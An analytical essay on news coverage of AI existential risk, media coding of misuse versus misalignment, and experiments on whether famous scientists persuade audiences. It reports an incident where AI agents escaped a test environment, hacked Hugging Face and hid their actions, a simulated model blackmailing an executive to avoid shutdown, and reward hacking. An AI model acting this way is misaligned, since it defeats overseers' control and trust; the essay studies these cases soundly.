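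Sentences about extinction became more common, but sentences about other dangers increased faster, so the existential share of sentences that presented AI as a danger fell from about a third to about a quarter. In both periods, the largest group of these sentences mentioned the dangers of AI without saying what they were. The readers saw each sentence on its own, so some writers may have named the dangers in the next sentence.

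### Why the rankings differ

The three percentages for existential risk have different denominators.

| Study | The percentage is a share of | Existential risk |
|---|---|---:|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles reporting any harm or risk from AI | 7.2% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues, after ChatGPT | Sentences about AI that use the language of danger | 16.5–17.5% |
| García-Orosa and colleagues, Spain | Passages that use the word "risk" and identify what is in danger | 27.7% |

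The 27-country study counts articles, so a passing reference to extinction counts as much as a whole feature about it. The other two studies count passages, so an article that mentions extinction five times could count up to five times. This gives more weight to articles that dwell on a danger.

Where existential risk ranks also depends on how finely the researchers divided the other risks. Allaham and his co-authors put jobs, fraud and elections into one societal category, which easily came first. The Spanish researchers counted risks to individuals and risks to the economy separately. Together, the two would have made up 44 percent of the passages, and "civilisation and humanity" would have dropped from first place to second.

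Nearly half of the 152 Spanish passages about humanity appeared in two months, with 31 in May 2023 and 42 in November, the month of the British government's AI Safety Summit. García-Orosa and colleagues linked the May figure to the one-sentence statement on extinction, but that statement came out on 30 May, so it cannot account for most of the month. Hinton's resignation from Google, reported on 1 May, probably explains some of the May passages.

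All of these counts stop by October 2024, nearly two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Existential risk and loss of control may well take up a larger share of AI news now.

### Left, right and the meaning of misuse

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-wing outlets. The gap is small, but a second study by the same team suggests that the two sides also worried about different things.

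In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications into seven domains. One domain covers malicious actors and misuse, and another covers the safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems.

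| Country | Articles reporting misuse | Articles reporting system safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Australia | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Britain | 38.0% | 18.9% |
| Israel | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| India | 34.6% | 14.8% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 18.4% |
| United States | 31.1% | 20.1% |

Misuse was a more common subject than the failures of AI systems in every country. Across the whole sample, misuse appeared in a third of the articles and AI system failures appeared in 19 percent.

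Among American outlets, those on the right reported misuse most often, in 43.1 percent of their articles, followed by those on the left with 36.2 percent. Much of this coverage was about politics. Right-wing outlets accused the government of using AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets worried about far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud. Very few of the left-wing articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons, the kind of misuse that most worries people concerned about catastrophe.

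These differences are a poor guide to conservative news in general. Right-wing outlets supplied less than 6 percent of the American articles. The two that supplied the most were Hot Air, a commentary site, and NewsBusters, which exists to expose liberal bias in the media and so will naturally find a lot of it in chatbots.

### Whether the categories separate misuse from misalignment

Researchers can quickly test any coding scheme by checking whether it classifies the fraudster's chatbot as misuse and the CoastRunners boat's faulty goal as misalignment.

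The 27-country study doesn't separate misuse from misalignment, because it defined existential risk by its outcome, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The researchers' examples include an AI acting against human interests, but a plague engineered with AI's help would also fit the definition. They spread misuse over several categories, with fraud under societal risks, cybercrime under legal ones and weapons under content safety. The boat, the simplest example of misalignment, would probably have gone under malfunctions. The researchers left that category out of their comparison because GPT-4o was bad at recognising it, so the boat would not have appeared in their main results.

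The Spanish researchers sorted risks by who or what might be harmed, so a terrorist's virus and a runaway superintelligence fall into the same group because both threaten humanity. Ryazanov and colleagues improved on this by giving crime its own category, but their existential category still groups risks by outcome.

The MIT classification comes closest to separating misuse from misalignment. It has a domain for misuse and, within the domain on AI systems, a subcategory for AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The definition mentions reward hacking, the technical name for what the boat did. But Allaham and colleagues published figures only for whole domains, and the domain that contains misalignment also covers unreliable systems, systems that nobody can interpret, and the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious.

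The domain that is supposed to cover failures of the AI system itself also includes some concern about misuse. Among the examples given for it, left-wing American articles complained that ChatGPT relied on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", which matters largely because weak guardrails let people misuse a system. Right-wing articles in the same domain warned of AI annihilating humankind.

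GPT-4o also had to put each summary in a single domain, so it would have had to choose one for Hinton's example of Putin's robots, which involves both misuse and misalignment. The appendix does not clarify such cases, because the sorting instructions printed there list the categories of the 27-country study instead of MIT's.

An article could contain several summaries, so the researchers could have counted how many articles reported both domains. But that count would not measure confusion between misuse and misalignment, because an article that carefully distinguished them would count the same as one that treated them as the same thing.

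No one has measured how often news reports mix misuse with misalignment. The impression that they do so frequently is based on examples, usually collected by people who were looking for them.

*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) surveys British newspaper coverage from 2007 to June 2023, using about 200 articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". Because every article contained the phrase, the survey cannot show what share of AI news mentioned existential risk, but it does show what appeared alongside the phrase.

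In August 2017, the Guardian covered a call by Elon Musk and 115 other specialists for a ban on autonomous weapons. One sentence mentioned both Musk's signature and his view that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, but did not explain how the two were connected. A weapons ban would restrain armies that want machines to kill people, but it would do little about a civilian system that pursued the wrong goal.

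A Financial Times article from April 2023 correctly described alignment as making the goals of powerful systems match human values. Its example was that researchers had trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about how to self-harm. This is part of alignment, because developers intend the model to refuse and use alignment methods to make it do so. But a reader could easily conclude that alignment only means stopping a chatbot from answering harmful questions, when a system can also be misaligned without anyone asking it for something harmful.

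Nerlich admitted that when she began drafting her survey, she had heard of alignment only in connection with car tyres. Her collection included Hawking's remark that the real risk is competence, not malice, so an explanation of the problem was available in the British press but easy to miss.

Comparisons can also blur the distinction between misuse and misalignment. According to the University of Manchester, the study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo found that all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The university's summary gives no percentages. Such comparisons convey how bad the harm could be but not what would cause it. Climate change is closer to misalignment because it is a side effect of people pursuing other aims, whereas somebody has to decide to launch a nuclear missile.

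### Two reports coded by hand

A better codebook would record what causes each danger in a report, who or what does the harm, and what would prevent it. Two reports from autumn 2026 show how this works. Both feature Hinton and call him the godfather of AI in the headline.

Ma's (2026) Fortune article, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported on an interview Hinton gave to the Atlantic. According to the rest of the headline, AI may form subgoals that make it want to get rid of people "even without a bad actor".

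Kennedy (2026) began *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, written for Channel 4 News, with Anthropic's arrival on the stock market. She wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had become infamous for warnings ranging from the misuse of AI "by malign actors to make bioweapons" to superintelligent AI wiping out humanity. The coding below covers the whole Fortune article but only the sentence about Amodei's warnings from Channel 4.

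| Danger | Cause | Agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune: AI gets rid of people | Subgoals that the AI forms while pursuing a goal people gave it | The AI | Independent evaluators who test models, much as a regulator checks medicines |
| Channel 4: bioweapons | Misuse of AI | Malign actors | None |
| Channel 4: extinction | None | Superintelligent AI | None |

The Fortune article has an entry in every column, and the headline alone includes both the cause and the agent. Ma also included Hinton's example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide. In that example, a moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way was to get rid of people, while a cleverer one would realise that the people who asked wanted a better world to live in.

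The article also reported Hinton's argument that a system much smarter than people may take control from them simply because doing so is an effective way to get things done. Such a system could understand exactly what people meant and still not make their well-being its main concern. Without this argument, readers might have thought that greater intelligence would solve the problem.

Hinton's remedy fits the cause reasonably well, because independent evaluators could look for models that pursue goals nobody intended. This is harder if a model can deceive them, and the article reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack conspired to hide what they had done. The weakest part of the headline is the phrase "want to get rid of people", which sounds like hatred to readers who don't reach the explanation about carbon dioxide.

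The Channel 4 sentence names a different agent for each danger, but its "from" one "to" the other wording puts them on a single scale, as if extinction by AI were a larger version of a bioweapons attack. The sentence gives a cause for the attack but none for extinction, so readers may well assume that both have the same cause.

Later in the article, Kennedy quoted Hinton's warning that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to its goals. She also mentioned regulations and safety systems that he and others want in place before AI can develop its own successors. The article as a whole would score better than the sentence. Researchers would miss these later passages if they coded single sentences, but coding whole articles wouldn't capture what a hurried reader takes from the opening.

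A clearer version of the sentence could read:

Amodei warns that malign actors could use AI to make bioweapons. Separately, he warns that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton says such a system might see people as an obstacle to its goal, so nobody would have to intend the harm. Blocking dangerous requests could help prevent bioweapons, but it would not help against an AI whose own goals have gone wrong.

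This version is about twice as long as the original, and an editor might reasonably object to spending so many words on a side point. But a sentence shorter than the original could still separate what people might do with AI from what an AI might do itself: "Amodei warns that malign actors could use AI to make bioweapons and that, even without them, a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity." The words "even without them", like "even without a bad actor" in the Fortune headline, show that the second danger doesn't depend on malicious people. Readers would still need the longer version to learn why an AI might do such a thing.

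### The case for reporting the risks together

There are good reasons to cover misuse and misalignment in the same article, since the same few companies build the systems that could lead to either, and the same abilities make both more dangerous. The MIT classification used by Allaham and colleagues has a subcategory for dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and weapons development. Under its definition, these could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or a simple failure. For example, a model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to a criminal and also better equipped to escape from its developer.

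Some safeguards help against both misuse and misalignment, because the two can depend on the same abilities. A government that requires independent tests of a model's hacking ability before release gains some protection against criminals who would use the model to hack, and against a model that would hack its way out of its developer's control. An article about such a proposal that mentioned only one of these dangers would understate the case for it.

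García-Orosa and colleagues quote a Wall Street Journal report, republished in Spain, in which Max Tegmark suggested that a division between people worried about fairness and people worried about extinction benefits companies by helping them avoid regulation. His argument also applies to misuse and misalignment, although he was not discussing them in particular. If campaigners against AI fraud and campaigners against loss of control treat each other as rivals for attention, a company that opposes both kinds of rule can avoid them more easily.

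Some real cases would also be hard to classify as only misuse or only misalignment. If a criminal tells an AI agent to steal from a bank and the agent decides to disable the police computers as well, the theft is misuse, but the criminal never asked for the attack on the police. A reporter who used only one label would leave out part of what happened.

The argument against reporting misuse and misalignment together is that they need partly different remedies, and some measures help with one while making the other worse. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, for example, outside researchers can look inside it for signs of misalignment, but criminals can also strip out its safeguards.

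Stories that cover misuse and misalignment together also tend to favour misuse, the danger readers already understand. A story that mentions both terrorists and misaligned AI lets readers blame terrorists for both dangers, and they may come away believing that better policing would solve the whole problem. These content analyses cannot show whether readers draw that conclusion.

The objection is to articles that list the dangers without saying how they differ. Ma reported Hinton's point that bad actors such as Putin could give an AI nefarious goals, and in the next sentence quoted him saying that an AI might form harmful subgoals without a bad actor. Readers could tell the two dangers apart. An article on independent testing could do the same by explaining that testing whether a model can help build a weapon does not show whether the model has goals that nobody gave it.

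## Tests of whether a famous messenger changes minds

To test whether Hinton's name persuades people, researchers have to give them the same message under different names and compare their views afterwards. No published experiment appears to have done this with Hinton or Bengio. The closest tests involve technology executives, unnamed scientists, a film star and a biologist famous for attacking religion.

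Whether a name ought to persuade anyone is a separate question, and sometimes it should.

### When it makes sense to trust a famous expert

Few people can check an argument about neural networks or the engineering of a bridge they drive over, so it is reasonable to rely on somebody who can. A reader who takes Hinton more seriously than a stranger on the internet is using good evidence about who is likely to know.

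How far a warning should move that reader depends on how much likelier the expert would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real. An expert would warn of it 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the reader should put the chance at:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.17

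The warning has more than tripled the reader's estimate, from 5 percent to 17 percent. If an expert had an 80 percent chance of giving the warning whether or not the risk was real, the estimate should stay at 5 percent, however eminent he is.

A famous scientist's warning is weaker evidence of danger when readers learn of it from the news, because editors choose whom to feature. Among thousands of AI researchers, at least one famous one would probably be worried whether or not the danger was real. Readers would learn more from the opinion of a scientist they had picked before knowing what he or she thought.

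A second famous name may also add less than it seems to. If Bengio was as reliable as the expert in the example, his warning would raise the estimate from 17 percent to about 46 if he had reached his view separately, but by much less if he and Hinton had found the same argument convincing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction beside Elon Musk's, which has been as high as 20 percent. The figures are similar, but neither can be calculated from past cases, and the two men have had years to hear the same arguments.

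The strength of a warning as evidence also depends on the speaker's motive, which a job title doesn't reveal. Axios also described the reaction to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people took his post for either a public relations blunder or a marketing ploy. The warning is stronger evidence if the post was a blunder than if it was marketing, because employees seldom embarrass their company over something they don't believe.

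Deferring to experts gets much harder when they disagree, because a layperson cannot defer to both sides. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

Field also surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI were generally overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Some must have agreed with both statements, a sensible position that a televised debate between opponents would be unlikely to show.

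People usually warn that celebrity scientists speak outside their field, as Hawking did on AI. Field's survey suggests that even a distinguished career in AI doesn't guarantee that someone has examined the argument that Hawking took from Omohundro and that Hinton is making. The argument is technically known as "instrumental convergence", and 63 percent of the AI experts surveyed had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

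The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Field concluded that researchers should start by explaining the concepts, but people who were already worried may have read more about the subject. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages are rough at best.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, chosen partly because he is so highly regarded, and another was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. The choice of passage had no clear effect on participants' views. However, each passage had fewer than 30 readers, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large. The participants were also experts, who are probably the people least likely to change their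 minds because of a colleague's reputation.

### The nearest thing to a test of Hinton

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it made little difference. Their experiment included the New York Times article about Hinton's resignation. To check that reading could change anybody's views in one sitting, they gave a separate group of 97 Americans a packet about the dangers of AI.

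The packet held excerpts from three texts: the article about Hinton, an overview of catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. After reading them, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing.

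It is impossible to say how much of this was due to Hinton, because nobody read a version of the packet without him or with his name removed. The blackmail story alone might have been enough to produce the same result.

The result on loss of control was surprisingly inconclusive. The overview explained how a system could pursue a faulty goal and seek power, and the Anthropic text described a model threatening an executive who planned to shut it down. These descriptions might well have made readers more likely to agree that people could lose the ability to turn AI off.

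One possible reason is that the researchers asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading. If the later questions were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a real change. The researchers also changed the questions about safety testing, which could have exaggerated the fall in confidence. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times, so that result is more reliable.

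One question about testing was how far it could prevent an AI system's "use for harmful purposes". This describes misuse, but two of the three texts were mainly about misalignment. Someone could lose faith in testing as a defence against criminals without learning anything about a system with the wrong goal.

A proper test would need four versions of one article. Two would name Hinton and two would credit the same words to "a computer scientist". In each pair, one version would include his argument about sub-goals and the other would say only that AI could wipe out humanity. Researchers would randomly assign readers to a version and ask them how the harm would happen, how likely it was and what would prevent it. They could then see whether the name made readers more worried, whether it made them pay more attention to the explanation, or whether only the explanation affected their answers.

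### Three executives and one break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a message, so researchers can follow their reactions moment by moment.

The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, more details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack, which had what they called "a sizable persuasive effect" and horrified many participants.

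The comparison cannot show that events persuade people and famous names don't, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the attack. The researchers also made other changes to the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledging that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The news had changed too, but most participants had not heard of the attack, so the script probably mattered more.

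The three names were also a poor choice for testing the effect of scientific fame. Fortune (2024) reported a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 74 percent of people trusted scientists to tell them the truth about innovations, compared with 51 percent for chief executives. Conservatives who were unmoved by Altman might or might not have listened to Hinton.

Engagious did not name a sponsor or say how many people took part. The missing sponsor matters because the summary reads like advice to a campaign. Its main finding is that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", and a client who wanted such a narrative would care less whether listeners understood the danger.

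The difference between the two scripts still makes sense. Listeners had to trust an executive to believe his warning, but they could judge the Hugging Face story for themselves, because agents had escaped a test environment, hacked another company and used deception.

An incident can also mislead people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that AI agents can escape their limits but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, and a horrified listener may not distinguish between these claims.

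The July groups supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch", but also more say for citizens over data centres, which has little to do with misalignment. If people would support the policies anyway, their support doesn't show that they learned anything from the warning.

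Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that warnings from authority figures have mobilized the public. They point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and heavy news coverage, and that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI barely moved from about 60 percent in polls. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025.

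Some of the researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise campaigners, and they were looking for messages that would get people to act. Their evidence is better on whether people acted than on whether they were persuaded, since someone can believe Hinton without ever searching for "AI extinction" online. A steady 60 percent could mean that the warnings failed, or that they kept people concerned who would otherwise have lost interest.

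### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured an audience's beliefs through surveys before and after a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, a well-known advocate who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions.

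Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. People who said they had known less about the subject changed their estimates most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
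|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. The median estimate rose from 50 percent to 70, which looks much larger than the change in the average. People chose from a few broad ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

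The study had no control group, so there is no way to know how many people would have changed their answers after a different talk, or simply on being asked again. Some may have given a higher number to be polite, though the survey was anonymous. The two people on stage also wrote the study, so they had a stake in finding that the talk had changed minds.

Respondents reported their prior familiarity only after the event, so people who found the arguments new and striking may have concluded that they had known very little beforehand. This would produce some of the pattern by familiarity in the table even if actual knowledge made no difference.

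Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5 percent and average was 16.2 percent. The Harvard audience's answers started far above both figures and rose further. This doesn't prove the audience wrong, because the surveyed researchers were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since the survey.

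Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. This is more worrying, because an hour is enough time to follow an argument for the first time but hardly enough to learn what its best critics think. Kestin did raise objections, including the possibility that language models understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing. The two experts who lowered their estimates may have found such points persuasive, but two people are too few to show a trend.

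Soares is much less famous than Hinton, and his audience heard a long argument rather than a name in a headline. The study is therefore better evidence of what an hour of explanation can do than of what celebrity can do. It would have been more informative if the researchers had asked the audience to explain how a misaligned system might cause harm.

### Scientists against journalists

A larger experiment changed the messenger while keeping the message nearly the same. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI saving energy in buildings, bad news about how much electricity AI uses, or nothing. In each group that read news, half the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist.

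Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each message changed the average rating, compared with people who had read nothing.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good news | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content made a big difference, but the messenger mattered for only one of the study's many outcomes, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

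This is surprising because 74 percent of respondents in the Edelman survey trusted scientists, while only 47 percent trusted journalists. A Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of American adults also found university researchers among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one adult in five trusted nobody. Researchers evidently can't use stated trust to predict how much a messenger will persuade.

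None of the messengers was famous, and the design may also have hidden some of the effect of trust. In the journalist's version, a news outlet reported what scientists had found, so both groups knew that scientists were behind the claim.

The effect of a famous messenger could also depend on the subject. A message about AI's electricity use contains facts that readers can weigh, such as a comparison with the energy use of whole countries. A headline like "AI could end humanity, top physicist warns" gives them little to judge besides the physicist's reputation, so they may rely much more on who is speaking. If so, an experiment on energy use would underestimate the effect of Hinton's name on a bare warning, but would be a better guide to its effect in an article that explains his argument.

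The bad news about electricity also made people about ten points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, although nothing in the message was about extinction or loss of control. Readers seem to have judged AI as good or bad overall rather than telling its risks apart.

Another American experiment supports the finding that messengers matter less than messages. According to Hedrih (2026), researchers showed more than 1,500 people messages on subjects such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some people that an AI system had written the message and others that a human expert had. Most believed what they were told, but the supposed author had no effect on how persuasive the messages were. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average.

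A Chinese experiment from April 2026 deals more directly with AI risk. *Data for* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at an invented post about a danger from AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post appeared to come from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, or "science key opinion leaders", online personalities who explain science to large followings. These personalities are the closest any of the AI experiments come to testing a celebrity scientist.

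Zhang published the data and the design but not the findings. The experiment measured credibility, fear, and trust in AI and in science, so it could show whether readers find an online personality more believable or more frightening than a scientist. Because it did not measure understanding, it could not show who explains a danger best. Each source had only about 106 readers, split between two kinds of risk, so small differences between sources would be hard to detect.

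### Richard Dawkins and his audiences

Research on real celebrity scientists is mostly about evolution, and especially about Richard Dawkins, a biologist who has written popular books on the subject and campaigned against religion. In *The Dawkins effect?* (2021), Amy Unsworth and David Voas analysed a national survey that asked people in Britain about Dawkins, Hawking and the television presenters David Attenborough and Brian Cox. A polling company carried out the survey in August 2014, according to Frazier's *'Dawkins Effect'?* (2021).

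Among people with no religion, those who knew of Dawkins as a scientist were more likely to have become more accepting of evolution. Among Muslims and Pentecostal Christians, those who knew of him as both a scientist and a critic of religion were more likely to have become less accepting.

Trust in Dawkins varied just as widely. About 78 percent of non-religious people thought he gave reliable information about science, compared with roughly a quarter of Pentecostals and a fifth of independent evangelicals. About 90 percent of non-religious people, Anglicans and Catholics trusted each of Hawking, Attenborough and Cox.

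However, high trust did not go with changed minds. Among non-religious people, only Dawkins was linked to greater acceptance of evolution, even though the other three were more trusted. Hawking's result is easy to explain, since he was a physicist and 93 percent of people associated him with science, which left very few people for comparison. The results for Attenborough and Cox are harder to explain because both had done a great deal to popularize evolution. Their audiences may have already believed what they were told.

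These are associations, and people may have changed their minds about evolution before they heard of Dawkins. Someone who had come to accept it might then have bought his books, and a Pentecostal who had turned against it might then have noticed him as an opponent. Ellwood (2021) covered the research under the headline *Celebrity scientists tend to sway the public toward greater acceptance of evolution*, which presents the correlation as an effect.

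*The influence of science popularizers on the public's view of religion*, by the sociologists Christopher Scheitle and Elaine Howard Ecklund, describes a US experiment that varied what people knew about Dawkins. Using a survey of 10,241 adults, the researchers asked half the respondents whether they had heard of Dawkins and the other half whether they had heard of Francis Collins, a geneticist and devout Christian who led the Human Genome Project. Some of those who had not heard of the man they were asked about then read a short description of him (Dolan, 2015, *Study*).

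Reading about Dawkins had no effect on how people saw the relationship between science and religion, but reading about Collins made them more likely to think the two could work together. Scheitle and Ecklund suggested that Dawkins told people nothing new because they already expected scientists to be atheists, whereas Collins surprised them.

NHPR suggested that Dawkins might backfire by convincing religious people that they had to choose, and that they would then choose religion. The experiment found no sign of this. It doesn't contradict the British survey, though, because it asked about religion rather than evolution and gave the descriptions only to people who had never heard of Dawkins. Because they didn't know him, the experiment was not really a test of fame, but of whether a few sentences about an accomplished stranger could change people's views.

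Collins was also evidence for his own claim, since a leading scientist who is a devout Christian shows that one person can be both. Hinton's case is only partly similar. An inventor warning against his own invention is surprising, which may have helped make his resignation a big story. But his worry shows only that an expert can be worried, and after more than three years of "godfather of AI warns" headlines, it probably surprises few people.

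News coverage of evolution in Britain relied heavily on Richard Dawkins, the scientist whom religious audiences trusted least. *Networking expertise*, a study of a public controversy over creationism, found that he was the most quoted source in its sample, with 21 of the 76 quotations from scientific experts. In only four of the 76 did the expert say that scientific and religious accounts could both be true. Dawkins was a very poor spokesman for reaching evangelicals, though an excellent one for a lively argument.

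Many scientists disliked how Richard Dawkins represented science. For *Responding to Richard*, Johnson, Ecklund and colleagues (2016) interviewed 48 biologists and physicists at British universities. His supporters valued him as a provocateur who defended the authority of science. His critics, some of them not religious, thought he misrepresented science and scientists, and they wanted scientists to promote science rather than themselves. Scientists may be wrong about a celebrity's influence, but the interviews do show that the best-known person in a field may not represent the views of others in it.

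AI risk does not divide people by religion in the same way, but politics could have a similar effect. Hinton's appearance at Bernie Sanders's briefing might make conservatives more suspicious of him, even though the briefing was bipartisan. Engagious found that conservatives already discounted warnings from technology executives, but nobody seems to have tested whether they also discount Hinton's.

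### George Clooney and the professor

Actors and musicians have no expertise in AI, yet they may persuade more people than scientists do. In *Celebrity Opinion Influences Public Acceptance of Human Evolution*, Arnocky, Bozek and colleagues (2018) tested celebrity influence with fake magazine articles that recommended a book supporting evolution, a book opposing it, or a novel about the Second World War. In a first experiment, with 150 students, the recommendations had no effect on their own.

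The researchers then attached a name to the recommendation, randomly assigning 360 students to read it as the work of either George Clooney or "George Rooney", an invented biology professor at a prestigious American university. Students who read Clooney's praise for the book supporting evolution scored 80.5 on a standard questionnaire about accepting evolution. Those who read his praise for the book attacking it scored 70.7, and those who read about the novel scored 76.4. The professor's recommendations made no significant difference.

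Clooney had the same kind of effect on 157 people recruited in shops and a library. Compared with the novel, his praise for the book against evolution lowered the average score by nearly five points, while his praise for the book in favour raised it by only one. In an experiment with 166 students, Emma Watson's endorsements produced a gap of about six points between the books for and against evolution, though neither book's result differed clearly from the novel's.

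These experiments suggest that editors who put Prince Harry in the headline about superintelligence could have chosen an effective messenger. They also show that an effective messenger does not help readers reason, because Clooney moved people away from a well-established scientific theory at least as easily as towards it, using arguments that had no effect without him.

The results are weaker evidence that celebrities are more persuasive than scientists. The students knew Clooney as a real, familiar and handsome man, but knew none of this about the professor. Separating fame from expertise would have required a famous professor, such as Hinton, and the researchers suggested celebrity scientists as a subject for future work. Participants also answered the questionnaire right after reading, so the researchers couldn't tell whether Clooney's influence lasted.

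### Reporting a name alongside the rest of the field

Reporters who quote a famous scientist could limit the harm by saying where other experts stand. Dixon and Clarke's vaccine experiment suggested that only adding an opponent can mislead people. The usual alternative is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which an article gives both views and says which one most of the evidence supports. A reporter could do this in a sentence for the MMR vaccine, but the question of extinction from AI is not settled, so an accurate sentence about it has to describe the range of expert opinion.

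The 2023 survey of AI researchers offers one way to do it. The average estimate of 16.2 percent was more than three times the median of 5 percent because a minority gave very high figures. A reporter who printed only the average would make the typical researcher sound more worried than he was, and one who printed only the median would hide the minority. A fair version might read:

Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 percent or less, but some gave much higher figures.

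This comparison places Hinton's estimate above the typical researcher's but close to the average, so he doesn't speak for his whole field, but his view isn't a fringe one either. Including it takes two sentences and helps readers judge his estimate without settling the argument over his past forecasts.

Counting expert opinions has limits too. If most of Field's participants barely knew the argument about sub-goals, some low estimates may come from people who had never considered it, and some high ones may come from people who chose to work on AI safety because they were already afraid. Reporters can partly make up for this by giving the reason behind an estimate. "Hinton says almost any goal is easier to reach with more control" is about as long as a description of him as the godfather of AI and a Nobel laureate, and readers who have never heard of him can still think about whether it is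 true.

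## Experiments with headlines and messages about AI risk

Two weeks after Hinton's resignation from Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that his warning had evoked science-fiction blockbusters. They wanted people to concentrate on the "problems of today". Their complaint rests on the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk from AI lowers concern about its present harms. If the hypothesis is right, even an article that explains misalignment well could do harm by drawing readers away from more urgent problems.

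### The case that extinction talk distracts

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

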